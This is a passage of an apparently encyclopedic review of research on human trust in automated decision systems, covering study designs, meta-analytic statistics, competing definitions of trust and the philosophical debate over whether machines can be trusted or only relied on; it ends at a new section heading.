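# Why People Trust or Distrust Automated Decision Systems: Causes, Conflicting Findings and the Meaning of Trust

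## Automated decision systems and how trust in them is studied

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a case. Banks use these systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans, and employers use them to sort job applications. Many people now also ask chatbots what to do about a rash or a tax bill. How much these systems help or harm depends partly on how closely people follow them, whether they are accurate or not. Researchers mostly study this response as trust, which is roughly a person's attitude that a system will serve their goals when they are uncertain and could come to harm.

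Studies of whether people trust algorithms have produced conflicting findings. Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Algorithm aversion* (2015) that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm does better than a human forecaster. Logg and colleagues found in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Announcing a review of this research, MIT Sloan (2025) said that people often prefer human decisions even where AI performs better, as it might in diagnosing skin cancer, yet readily turn to AI over human experts to forecast stock trends.

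### What counts as an automated decision system

The term "automated decision system" covers much more than AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* tells federal departments when the country's rules on such systems apply. The test is whether a system assists or replaces human judgement. A fixed set of rules can qualify, but only if people used their judgement to write it. Software that only summarises a file for the officer who makes the decision can also qualify. A spam filter does not qualify, and neither does a check that an applicant is over 18 where the regulation plainly requires it.

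Researchers use terms more loosely than the Canadian government does. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), "algorithm" in this literature can mean a decision support system, a robo-advisor, a forecasting tool, a chatbot or an expert system. A finding about "algorithms" may concern a simple formula or a chatbot, so it helps to check which one was studied.

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. An agency computes the score, and a bank employee approves or refuses the loan. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that assigning a score can itself be a decision (*To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023).

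A diagnostic aid marks a suspicious region on a scan or gives a probability that a lesion is malignant, and a doctor who has looked at the same image signs the report. Chatbots are harder to classify. The Canadian guide includes a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer but excludes one that only points clients to government websites. The guide does not cover asking a general-purpose chatbot whether to see a doctor, because no government decision is involved. This use is still central to the study of trust, since the chatbot recommends something and a person may act on it.

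### Users and decision subjects

A loan officer and a loan applicant have different things to lose from the same credit score. The officer is a user, someone who receives the system's output and acts on it. Users risk following the system when it is wrong or overruling it when it is right, and they may have to answer for the result. But they see many cases, can learn where the system tends to fail, and can often disregard it.

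The applicant is a decision subject, the person whom the output is about. If the system makes a mistake, the applicant can lose the loan. Applicants usually see a single outcome, often without the reasons for it, and they cannot decline to use a system that somebody else is using on them. In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) similarly distinguish users, who knowingly interact with AI to get something done, from subjects, who cannot stop using it. They add "controllers", who develop, buy, monitor or regulate the systems. A person can be both user and subject, for example when asking a chatbot about their own symptoms.

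The difference affects what a question about trust means. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) treats reported trust as willingness to be subjected to a decision-maker, and measures it on a scale from "no trust at all" to "extreme trust". That definition suits a loan applicant but fits a radiologist poorly, because a radiologist uses the system rather than being subject to its decisions. Researchers also study users' trust more often. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, counted 20 articles on users' trust, 12 on citizens' and four on developers'.

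### From clinical judgement to chatbots

The earliest research in this field was about accuracy. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts of outcomes such as recovery from illness or success on parole with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did about as well or better in nearly all of the twenty or so studies. Many clinicians still preferred their own judgement, and later work on algorithm aversion grew out of attempts to explain why.

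In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers and psychologists studied trust in machines that ran factories and aircraft while a human operator watched. They worried as much about too much trust as too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined three terms that the field still uses: misuse is relying on automation too heavily, disuse is neglecting it when it would help, and abuse is installing it without regard for how people will perform alongside it.

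Research on trust in AI draws much from earlier research on trust in automation. In *Two Decades of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) found that about 30% of the articles in their collection cite the same review of trust in automation, which Lee and See published in 2004 with systems such as autopilots in mind.

The same collection shows how fast the field grew. Benk and colleagues searched five databases for studies from 2000 to 2021 that measured people's trust in AI, and kept 538 of the 7,403 articles they found. The yearly number rose steadily from 2011 to 2018 and then steeply for three years. When the team extended the period to 2023, the total reached 1,156. Their Google Scholar search for the phrase "trust in AI" returned 180 results for the years until 2018, 1,150 for 2018 to 2020 and 2,160 for 2021 alone. Some of that growth must come from changing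 fashions in wording. The database search also deliberately excluded automated machinery, so these counts miss much of the older work on operators.

For later years, the best figures cover human-AI interaction as a whole. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract findings from 31,741 papers. The number of papers per year rose from 1,154 in 2021 to 8,743 in 2025, and trust was the most common outcome. The systems studied have also changed. The most-cited studies in Benk and colleagues' collection are mostly about robots and self-driving cars, while the most common system in the *Atlas* is a chatbot built on a large language model.

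### Four ways of studying trust

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of study.

In a **vignette** study, participants read and rate a short description of a decision that says either an algorithm or a manager made it. Researchers assign the versions at random and keep the rest of the text the same, so a reliable difference between the groups' ratings must come from who is said to have made the decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises an online experiment of this type that Lee ran in 2018. Participants judged algorithmic and human decisions about equally fair for scheduling and assigning work, but thought the algorithm less fair for hiring and evaluating staff.

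Vignettes are cheap, and they can put participants in the place of a decision subject or describe systems that nobody has built yet. But participants have never seen the system succeed or fail, and they usually lose nothing by answering carelessly.

Research on how consumers respond to AI relies heavily on written descriptions of it. Zehnle and colleagues (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from this research. Their published statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*, shows that 90% of the results came from studies that presented the AI only in text. About 15% were based on measured behaviour, 12% came from studies that gave participants a real incentive, and 5% came from field studies.

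Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it, and that it shrinks as studies become more realistic. The results only partly support this, because none of those four features makes a statistically significant difference on its own. Another design choice does make a significant difference, with average aversion about twice as large when the same participants judged both the human and the machine as when separate groups judged each. Comparing the two directly may itself strengthen the preference for the human.

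**Advice-taking experiments** measure what people do. A participant estimates something, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then sees advice from an algorithm or a human and gives a final answer. Someone who first says 70 kilograms, is advised 80 and settles on 75 has moved halfway toward the advice. Because researchers know the right answer, they can pay for accuracy and see whether participants follow good advice and ignore bad advice. But the experiments don't show why a participant moved. The participant might trust the algorithm, or might have had no idea of the answer and accepted any advice given. Also, usually only a small bonus is at stake, and nobody in the experiment is a decision subject.

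The **supervised-automation simulation** comes from research on operators. Lee and Moray, for example, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. In such studies the experimenter sets how reliable the automation is and can make it fail at a chosen moment. Because participants work with the system over many trials, this design is the best of the four at showing how trust falls after a fault and whether it recovers. However, the studies are laborious, which tends to keep samples small, and failures in the simulation have no real consequences. Results from trained operators at a control panel may also not apply to people who only occasionally consult a chatbot.

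**Population surveys** ask a representative sample of a country's residents what they think. No other design can measure how common an attitude is or compare countries properly. But the questions are often about "AI" in general, so one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car. A single survey also cannot establish causes. If people who say they understand AI also say they trust it, understanding may produce trust, trust may lead people to learn more, or a third factor, such as education, may cause both.

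Findings on transparency, meaning how much a system reveals about its workings, vary with the study method. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues extracted 103 findings on transparency and trust from observational studies without controls, which included one-off questionnaires. Of these, 94 reported that trust rises with transparency. Only 14 findings came from controlled experiments, of which eight reported an increase in trust and six reported no effect. These counts are rough because one paper can contribute several findings, and the team does not claim to explain the gap. A plausible explanation is that people who like a system rate it highly on everything, including transparency and trust.

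### The statistics

Surveys usually report a **correlation**, written *r*, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 (one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a perfect straight line). If five people rate their understanding of a system 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their trust in it 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, the two ratings mostly rise together and *r* is 0.8.

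Experiments compare groups, and since one team may use a seven-point scale and another a hundred-point scale, researchers convert the difference to a common unit. **Cohen's d** is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary:

d = (average for the algorithm − average for the human) / standard deviation

If people rate an algorithm 4.6 out of 7 on average and a human 4.9, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is −0.3/1.5, or −0.2. The minus sign means they prefer the human. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.2 and bell-shaped ratings, a person picked at random from the more favourable group gives a higher rating than a person picked at random from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

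A **meta-analysis** averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If one study finds a d of 0.6 and another, with three times the weight, finds 0, the average is 0.15. The usual method is a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between studies, depending on their people, task and system, and estimates the average of those effects.

Statisticians call the spread **heterogeneity**. A common measure is **I²**, the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance in who took part. If the results of ten studies have a variance of 0.10, and chance alone would produce 0.02, I² is 80%. Because I² is a share, it does not measure how far apart the true effects are. Very large studies can have a high I² even when they differ only slightly.

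The **prediction interval** does show it. *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* (Guddat, Grouven and colleagues, 2012) describes this interval as the region expected to contain about 95% of the true study effects. The more familiar confidence interval is much narrower because it covers only the uncertainty about the average. Adding studies usually narrows the confidence interval without reducing the disagreement between studies.

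In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies that compared responses to AI and to humans. In their supplement, they analyse situations that rate high on AI's capability and low on the need for personal treatment, where one would expect people to favour AI. Across 122 results from 9,693 participants, the average d is 0.20 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.30. Taken alone, these figures suggest that people prefer AI in such situations.

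But I² is 92%, and the 80% prediction interval runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a fifth of true effects should fall outside this range. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recommend also calculating what proportion of comparable studies to expect on each side of a threshold. If the true effects follow a bell curve, a little under 30% of them lie below zero, meaning that participants in those studies would prefer the human even though the average favours AI. Small studies will show a negative effect even more often because of sampling error.

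Zehnle and colleagues report an average effect in the other direction, an aversion to AI (d = −0.21), with a 95% prediction interval from −1.20 to 0.78. By the same arithmetic, about a third of the true effects still favour AI. Neither calculation is exact. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) urges caution even with methods that achieve the right coverage on average, since an individual interval can still contain more or less of the true effects than its stated level. The newest study in the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues dates from 2023, so the analysis does not cover today's chatbots.

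Even with a generous allowance for error, these intervals are wide enough that one experiment can correctly find aversion and another appreciation. But the two experiments must have differed in what they studied or in their conditions, because an I² above 90% means that chance explains very little of the disagreement.

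## What researchers mean by trust

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) describes a major inconsistency in how researchers define trust. Some treat it as an attitude, some as an intention and some as a behaviour. A person can have the attitude without the behaviour, or the reverse, so two studies of the same people and system could reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

Some philosophers object to studying trust in machines, because they think people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Most psychologists and engineers study it anyway, using definitions adapted from research on trust between people.

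### The main definitions

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about trust between two people at work, such as a manager and an employee. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another", which means having something to lose. This willingness is based on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the truster, and it must hold "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" that party.

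They separate this willingness from its causes. One cause is the truster's propensity to trust, a fairly stable readiness to trust people in general. The others are the truster's judgements of the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in the relevant domain. Benevolence means wanting to do the truster good for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable.

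Their example is an employee wondering whether to tell a mentor about a mistake. A skilled and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might use the information to benefit the company, while a devoted but inept one might tell the wrong person. A lack of skill, honesty or attachment can undermine trust.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from taking the risk. A manager who would happily give a subordinate an important account already trusts the subordinate, even before handing it over and risking anything. Trust also differs from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but they won't want to tell him when something goes wrong.

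Mayer and colleagues meant this definition to apply only when the truster perceives the other party as having a will, a condition that is easy to miss when applying it to machines. On their account, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. The definition therefore seems to fit a credit-scoring formula poorly. It may fit a chatbot better, at least for users who think the chatbot has intentions.

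Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They place this attitude in a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They apply the word "trust" only to the attitude because behaviour also depends on things like workload and the operator's confidence in her own skill. A researcher who calls the behaviour "trust" can no longer separate the effect of the attitude from these other influences.

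On their account, trust in automation has three bases. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people are using it as they intended. An operator might trust a pump controller because it has run well for weeks, because she understands its control rule, or because she knows that engineers designed it for this kind of plant. People can also trust automation before they have used it. In a study by Muir and Moray, operators started with a high level of trust because they had read a description of the automation's purpose.

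McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, wanted to define trust without treating software as if it had a will. They ask about a specific product, such as Microsoft Excel, and replace the human qualities with ones software can have. Functionality means having the features needed for the task, reliability means consistently working properly, and helpfulness means giving users adequate help, for instance through a help menu. They call beliefs about these qualities "trusting beliefs" and distinguish them from "trusting intention", the willingness to depend on the product when something could go wrong. *Trust in a specific technology* (McKnight, Carter and colleagues, 2011) later tested questionnaire measures of these ideas.

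The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Question about the other party | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | McKnight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it do the job? | Ability | Performance | Functionality |
| Does it go about the job in an acceptable way? | Integrity | Process | Reliability |
| Is it on my side? | Benevolence | Purpose | Helpfulness |

The match is loose, though. Lee and See count reliability as part of performance, whereas McKnight and colleagues treat it as the machine's version of integrity. The match is weakest in the bottom row, because whether a benefits algorithm is on someone's side is a different question from whether it has a useful help menu. Purpose can't safely stand in for benevolence either. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the field, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, that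 people can design a system with unethical intentions and use it exactly as planned.

Researchers have not settled on one set of qualities. *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (2011) reports that asking about human qualities and asking about system qualities both seem to work, but that it is unclear when to use each. *Why do users trust algorithms?* (Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues, 2022) describes both approaches in the research it reviews, and suggests that users may credit software that learns with human qualities, such as competence, rather than system qualities, such as functionality.

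Other authors equate trust with behaviour. Lee and See mention several who define it as an action, or as the vulnerability that results from the action. Experimental economists use a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who then decides how much to send back. They measure trust by the amount the first player sends. Some researchers have put an AI in the second player's place, although Everett and colleagues point out that an AI is unlikely to value money as people do.

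Researchers can observe behaviour directly, without worrying about how participants understood a question, but many things besides trust can produce the same behaviour. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) say that studies which measure only reliance do not measure trust. That follows if trust is an attitude, but researchers who define trust as behaviour reject that premise.

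A few definitions combine these ideas. Madsen and Gregor, whom Ashoori and Weisz quote, define trust in a decision aid as the extent to which a user is confident in its output and willing to act on it. This definition does not make clear whether a user who is confident in the output but unwilling to act on it trusts the aid.

### From trustworthiness to reliance

Most of these ideas fit into a chain, which Everett and colleagues take from the model by Mayer and colleagues:

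actual trustworthiness → perceived trustworthiness → trust → reliance

The actual trustworthiness of a radiologist's diagnostic aid includes how often it errs on her hospital's patients. Perceived trustworthiness is her opinion of such properties, and trust is her attitude toward depending on the aid. Reliance is what she does, such as adding a finding to her report because the aid marked it. Everett and colleagues stress that the sequence from actual trustworthiness to reliance is far from a rule, and that any step can fail to lead to the next.

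Users rarely know a system's error rate, so they judge its trustworthiness from whatever cues they have. People form impressions of one another's competence and character from very little information, including irrelevant features such as attractiveness, and Everett and colleagues argue that people judge AI in much the same way. Hearsay can also affect how people respond to a system. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to warnings, but Lee and See describe an experiment in which gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this slowdown.

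People's perception of a system can also stay the same when the system changes. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches a system. Calibration is the match between a person's level of trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% but a user's trust falls only from 80 to 75 on a hundred-point scale, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. Someone who trusts a chatbot's translations but not its legal citations has more specific trust than someone who trusts everything it produces equally.

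**From perceived trustworthiness to trust**

Two people can agree about a system's qualities and still trust it to different degrees because one is generally more trusting. A person may also think a system is very capable but trust it less because they suspect it serves someone else's interests.

This link is hard to test because many questionnaires ask both whether a system is reliable and whether the respondent trusts it, then combine the answers. Everett and colleagues doubt that it is always possible, or even desirable, to separate the two.

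Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, deliberately combine the two definitions. They call Lee and See's attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and reserve "trust" for the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe. In their account, a person compares how things might go with and without the system, and is then either willing to depend on it or not. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system but stays on her usual route in rush hour. She may think well of the system and still expect to do better without it, so what she says need not conflict with what she does.

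This neatly connects the two best-known definitions but changes one of them. Mayer and colleagues put the comparison with risk later, between the willingness and the act. In their model, the driver may well trust the system but not enough for this journey, whereas in the model by Wisniewski and colleagues she does not trust it.

Trust in automation does not always lead to reliance on it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A person with no alternative may also rely on automation without trusting it. What people say about systems can even contradict what they do. Lee and See cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were more likely to neglect the automated aids.

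Mayer and colleagues also expect the outcome of taking a risk to change how the truster sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. A manager who delegates a vital task and sees it done well thinks better of the employee. People who never use an automated system get no such evidence, so a mistaken first impression may last.

### Performance, morality and emotion

Everett and colleagues, drawing on work by Malle and Ullman, distinguish performance trust from moral trust. Performance trust concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Moral trust does not require the system to be a moral agent, only that people judge it as if it were one. Sincerity probably mattered little for early algorithms, but chatbots have a reputation for "lying" when they produce false statements.

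People's views of a system's performance and its morality can differ sharply. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which might be more efficient than soldiers. People still strongly distrust these weapons, largely because they see them as less moral. Everett and colleagues also describe a preprint on 20 AI systems, in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality was the stronger indicator for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

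Benevolence and integrity, as Mayer and colleagues describe them, are moral qualities, while functionality, reliability and helpfulness are about performance. A questionnaire on only the last three could record high trust from a claimant who thinks a benefits algorithm works exactly as the agency wants but is deeply unfair.

Researchers also distinguish cognitive from affective trust, a distinction Everett and colleagues trace to McAllister's work on organisations. Cognitive trust is based on evidence about the other party's capacities, and affective trust on an emotional response. This differs from the distinction between performance and morality. A user may feel warmly about an app's competence because it looks polished, or conclude from a company's record that its product is unethical.

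Everett and colleagues describe affective trust as the more irrational kind. Lee and See, however, consider trust ultimately an affective response, though reasoning and comparison with familiar cases also influence it. In their view, emotions are useful because they help people notice when something has departed from their expectations, and guide them when a system is too complex to understand.

Lee and See cite gambling experiments as support. Healthy participants showed a bodily stress response before risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex did much worse at the task. These experiments are evidence that emotion can help people decide well, but they did not involve automation.

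### Distrust and low trust

Someone who has never heard of a system has little trust in it but no reason to expect harm from it, while someone the system has wrongly accused of fraud may expect harm. Both might score low on a trust scale, though only the second person distrusts the system in the usual sense.

Lee and See use "distrust" differently, to mean trust that falls short of a system's capabilities. By their definition, a user who rates her trust at 70 out of 100 distrusts a system whose capabilities warrant 90, even if she thinks highly of it.

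Scharowski and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale or two separate dimensions, each of which can be high or low regardless of the other. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, a leading proponent of the two-dimensional view, argued that both attitudes make an uncertain world manageable. People who trust disregard possible bad outcomes, while people who distrust focus on them and take precautions.

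Scharowski and colleagues favour treating trust and distrust as two separate dimensions. They cite brain imaging that links trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. In their own experiment, 1,485 participants rated AI systems on a widely used 12-item questionnaire, and two factors fitted the answers better than one. But the five distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, and people sometimes answer such items differently because of the wording, so this result alone cannot establish that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

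People who seem to both trust and distrust a system may also simply be judging it on different tasks. A patient may trust a chatbot to explain a hospital letter but distrust it on drug doses. A single scale from distrust to trust for each task would describe these attitudes. Stronger evidence that trust and distrust are separate would be a person who strongly trusts and strongly distrusts the same system on the same task.

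Even if there is only one scale, it helps to know whether a low score reflects suspicion or unfamiliarity. A newcomer may need only some experience with the system, but the person falsely accused of fraud may want an explanation and a way to appeal. Jacovi and colleagues, whom Scharowski and colleagues follow here, call distrust warranted when a system is untrustworthy, so distrust is not always a problem to solve.

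### Four cases

When a person's attitude toward a system doesn't match their behaviour, whether they count as trusting it depends on the definition. In the table, the column for McKnight and colleagues uses their concept of trusting beliefs, not trusting intention.

| Case | Mayer and colleagues: willingness | Lee and See: attitude | McKnight and colleagues: beliefs | Trust as behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
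| A pilot must use an autopilot she doubts | No | No | No | Yes |
| A patient believes a diagnostic system is accurate but refuses it | Probably not | Depends on his goals | Largely yes | No |
| A benefits claimant has no choice about the algorithm | Only if she would accept it anyway | Depends on her attitude | Depends on her beliefs | Yes if exposure is enough; otherwise there is nothing to observe |
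| An operator relies on a system but checks every output | Doubtful | Depends on why he checks | Depends on why he checks | Yes by outputs used, no by checks made |

A log of the pilot's flights would show hours of reliance, but that reliance counts as trust only under a behavioural definition. Mayer and colleagues say that people may cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives. In a similar example from McKnight and colleagues, a pilot chooses whether to hand the controls to a co-pilot or to the autopilot. An observer can learn something about that pilot's trust from the choice, but only because there are two options.

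Whether the patient trusts the system depends largely on why he refuses it. He has most of the beliefs that McKnight and colleagues ask about. But he may suspect that the hospital bought the system to save money, in which case he doubts the system's purpose or the hospital's benevolence. Or his goals may include talking to a doctor who takes responsibility, which an accurate machine does not help with. The entry for Mayer and colleagues is "probably not" because he may still be somewhat willing to depend on the system, but not enough to outweigh the risk of a missed tumour.

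Some definitions of trust poorly fit decision subjects such as the claimant. Lee and See's "agent" acts on behalf of the person who trusts it, whereas the algorithm acts on behalf of the benefits agency. Mayer and colleagues, borrowing a distinction from Luhmann, say that trust involves choosing one course over others despite the chance of disappointment, but the claimant never chose to be vulnerable.

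Researchers can ask whether she would accept the algorithm if she had a choice, but they can't infer the answer from the fact that she applied for benefits. The study of laypeople's attitudes that treated trust as willingness to be subjected to a decision-maker used a similar question.

An operator who uses every output but also checks every output could be said to trust the system or to distrust it. Mayer and colleagues recommend counting more monitoring as less risk-taking. But the operator may check only because his employer requires it. And if his checks catch every error, he risks little by using the system, so he hardly needs to trust it. A researcher would learn more by seeing what he does when checking is optional and takes extra time.

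### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Such vocabulary makes it easy to commit what psychologists call the jingle fallacy (assuming that things are the same because they share a name) and the jangle fallacy (assuming that things differ because their names do). Both terms come from educational testing, where the psychologist Truman Kelley was using them in 1927.

A preprint by Everett and colleagues shows how the jingle fallacy could arise in research on AI. People in several countries received advice on moral questions from AI or human advisers. They said they trusted the AI advisers less, but changed their judgements to a similar extent after advice from either. One researcher could report from these data that people trust AI less than humans, and another that they trust the two about equally, simply because the first defines trust as what people say and the second as what they do.

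The jangle fallacy can arise within research on trust, as when Wisniewski and colleagues call "perceived trustworthiness" what Lee and See call "trust". It can also separate one field from another. In advice-taking experiments, trust researchers may treat the change from a participant's first estimate to their final answer as a behavioural measure of trust. In other experiments, a participant rates their belief in a conspiracy theory or support for a political candidate, talks to a chatbot and then rates it again, and researchers usually call the change persuasion.

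Everett and colleagues suggest that the two names may refer to similar things. In both designs, researchers measure how far people change their minds after hearing from an AI. But a chatbot that discusses politics gives arguments, and a good argument can convince someone who does not trust its source. When an algorithm supplies only a number, participants have little basis for changing their minds except their opinion of the algorithm, so a change of mind is better evidence of trust.

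## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers use the word "trust" only for relationships in which the other party could be disloyal. They say that people merely rely on things like ladders and lifts, meaning that people expect them to work and act on that expectation. If these philosophers are right, someone who follows a chatbot's advice only relies on it, and saying that she trusts it is a category mistake, which means applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing.

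The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, expressed this view in 2019. *Keep Trusting* reports that he called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

### The argument from betrayal

Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people means depending on their good will, while merely relying on them may mean depending only on their habits, fear or self-interest. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Customers may return to a shop where someone has poisoned the food, counting only on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

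Holton (1994) developed the idea by arguing that trust makes certain emotions fitting, such as betrayal when the other person fails and gratitude when they come through. Hawley (2014) replaced good will with commitment. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. If a neighbour usually drives past a bus stop at eight, a commuter hoping for a lift has no reason to feel betrayed when the neighbour takes another road, unless the neighbour had promised to come.

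Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust: Ethics, Artificial Intelligence, and Reliability*, applies these ideas to AI. The argument has three premises:

1. When trust fails, the truster can feel betrayed. When mere reliance fails, she can only be disappointed.
2. Only a party that could act from good will toward her, or from a commitment to her, can betray her.
3. AI systems have neither good will nor commitments.

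So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Ryan accepts that AI meets several other conditions for trust, since people can be confident in a system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he argues that nothing matters to an AI system, so it cannot be motivated by the thought that someone is counting on it. He also argues that it is not an appropriate target of blame. He discusses a robot chauffeur, imagined by the philosopher Herman Tavani, that will not run a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he grants that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no alternative.

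Ryan also worries that if people treat a self-driving car as the party they trusted, its manufacturer may find it easier to escape blame for a crash. This is a good reason to use the word "trust" carefully, but it does not show that trusting the car is impossible, because someone could trust a car and still sue its manufacturer.

He limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Today's chatbots handle a far wider range of tasks, but that alone doesn't refute his argument, which depends on whether a system can care about anything or bear responsibility. A system could be very versatile without doing either.

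### Trust without good will

The first premise is false if people can trust something that cannot betray them. In *Making Trust Safe for AI*, Viehoff (2023) discusses several philosophers, including Ferrario, Loi and Nickel, who hold that people can trust something that is not a full agent.

Ferrario and Loi connect trust with not monitoring. Roughly, a doctor who checks every output of a diagnostic aid relies on it, and a doctor who has stopped checking trusts it. This keeps trust distinct from reliance without requiring the aid to have feelings. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that Mayer and colleagues, by contrast, separate trust from monitoring.

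On Nickel's account of medical AI, clinicians trust an application when they give it discretionary authority over certain medical questions, and its developers take on commitments when they invite clinicians to do so. Baier similarly treats trust as handing over the care of something one values, along with some freedom to decide how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy as a babysitter, however kind his motives. Good will is therefore not enough for trustworthiness even on Baier's account, because the trusted party must also keep within the limits of what was handed over. Software can overstep such limits whether or not it can have motives.

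Ryan's main objection to thinner accounts of trust uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. If trust is only a prediction from past behaviour, the women can trust him, which Ryan finds absurd. A defender of the thin account could reply that they do trust him to follow the rules at work, but distrust him in most other respects. The example therefore won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think that motives matter.

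Accounts that explain trust as a lack of monitoring face a different objection. *Trustworthy AI* argues that one common understanding of trust makes it irresponsible to cultivate trust in AI, because doing so encourages negligence about safety, and that another makes the goal incoherent. If trusting a diagnostic aid means no longer checking it, a hospital should want its staff to trust the aid only where it has proved reliable enough to go unchecked.

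### Contracts and commitments

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) starts from Hawley's idea of commitment but calls it a contract. A contract is any behaviour, stated or implied, that the user expects of the system. She trusts the system to keep a contract if she thinks it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can actually keep it. Her trust is warranted only if that ability causes it. Trust based on an attractive screen design, for example, is unwarranted even if the system works.

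They insist that researchers state the contract explicitly, because "I trust this model" can mean many things. Suppose a credit model judges 90% of salaried applicants correctly but only 10% of self-employed ones. If the groups are the same size, it is right half the time, no better than chance. A loan officer who knows the pattern can still trust it on salaried applicants. A different contract, such as not discriminating by race, would need different evidence.

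This account doesn't require the machine to have good will, but it changes what a commitment is, because a machine that can keep a promise still hasn't made one. Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no real intent, and they chose the term "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. So when a system breaks a contract, its developers, not the machine, owed the user something, which is close to Ryan's view.

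They also speak of trust only when users attribute intentions to the system, and otherwise call it reliance. Two people could use the same app, expect the same things of it and act on it equally often, but by this definition only the one who thinks it has intentions would trust it. Ryan would call that person's trust misplaced.

The third premise, that machines have no commitments, is harder to assess for chatbots that their developers present as having a character. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) doubts that a mere tool can have the kind of commitments that would make it trustworthy. But it leaves room for systems that people treat as fitting targets of trust, as Askell and colleagues propose for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, though it says this may be a mistake. It mainly argues for consistency. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that is safe because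 it is not an agent. A safety argument that depends on preventing agency cannot also depend on the system's honesty, because honesty only makes sense where there can be reasons for trust or distrust.

### The people and institutions behind the system

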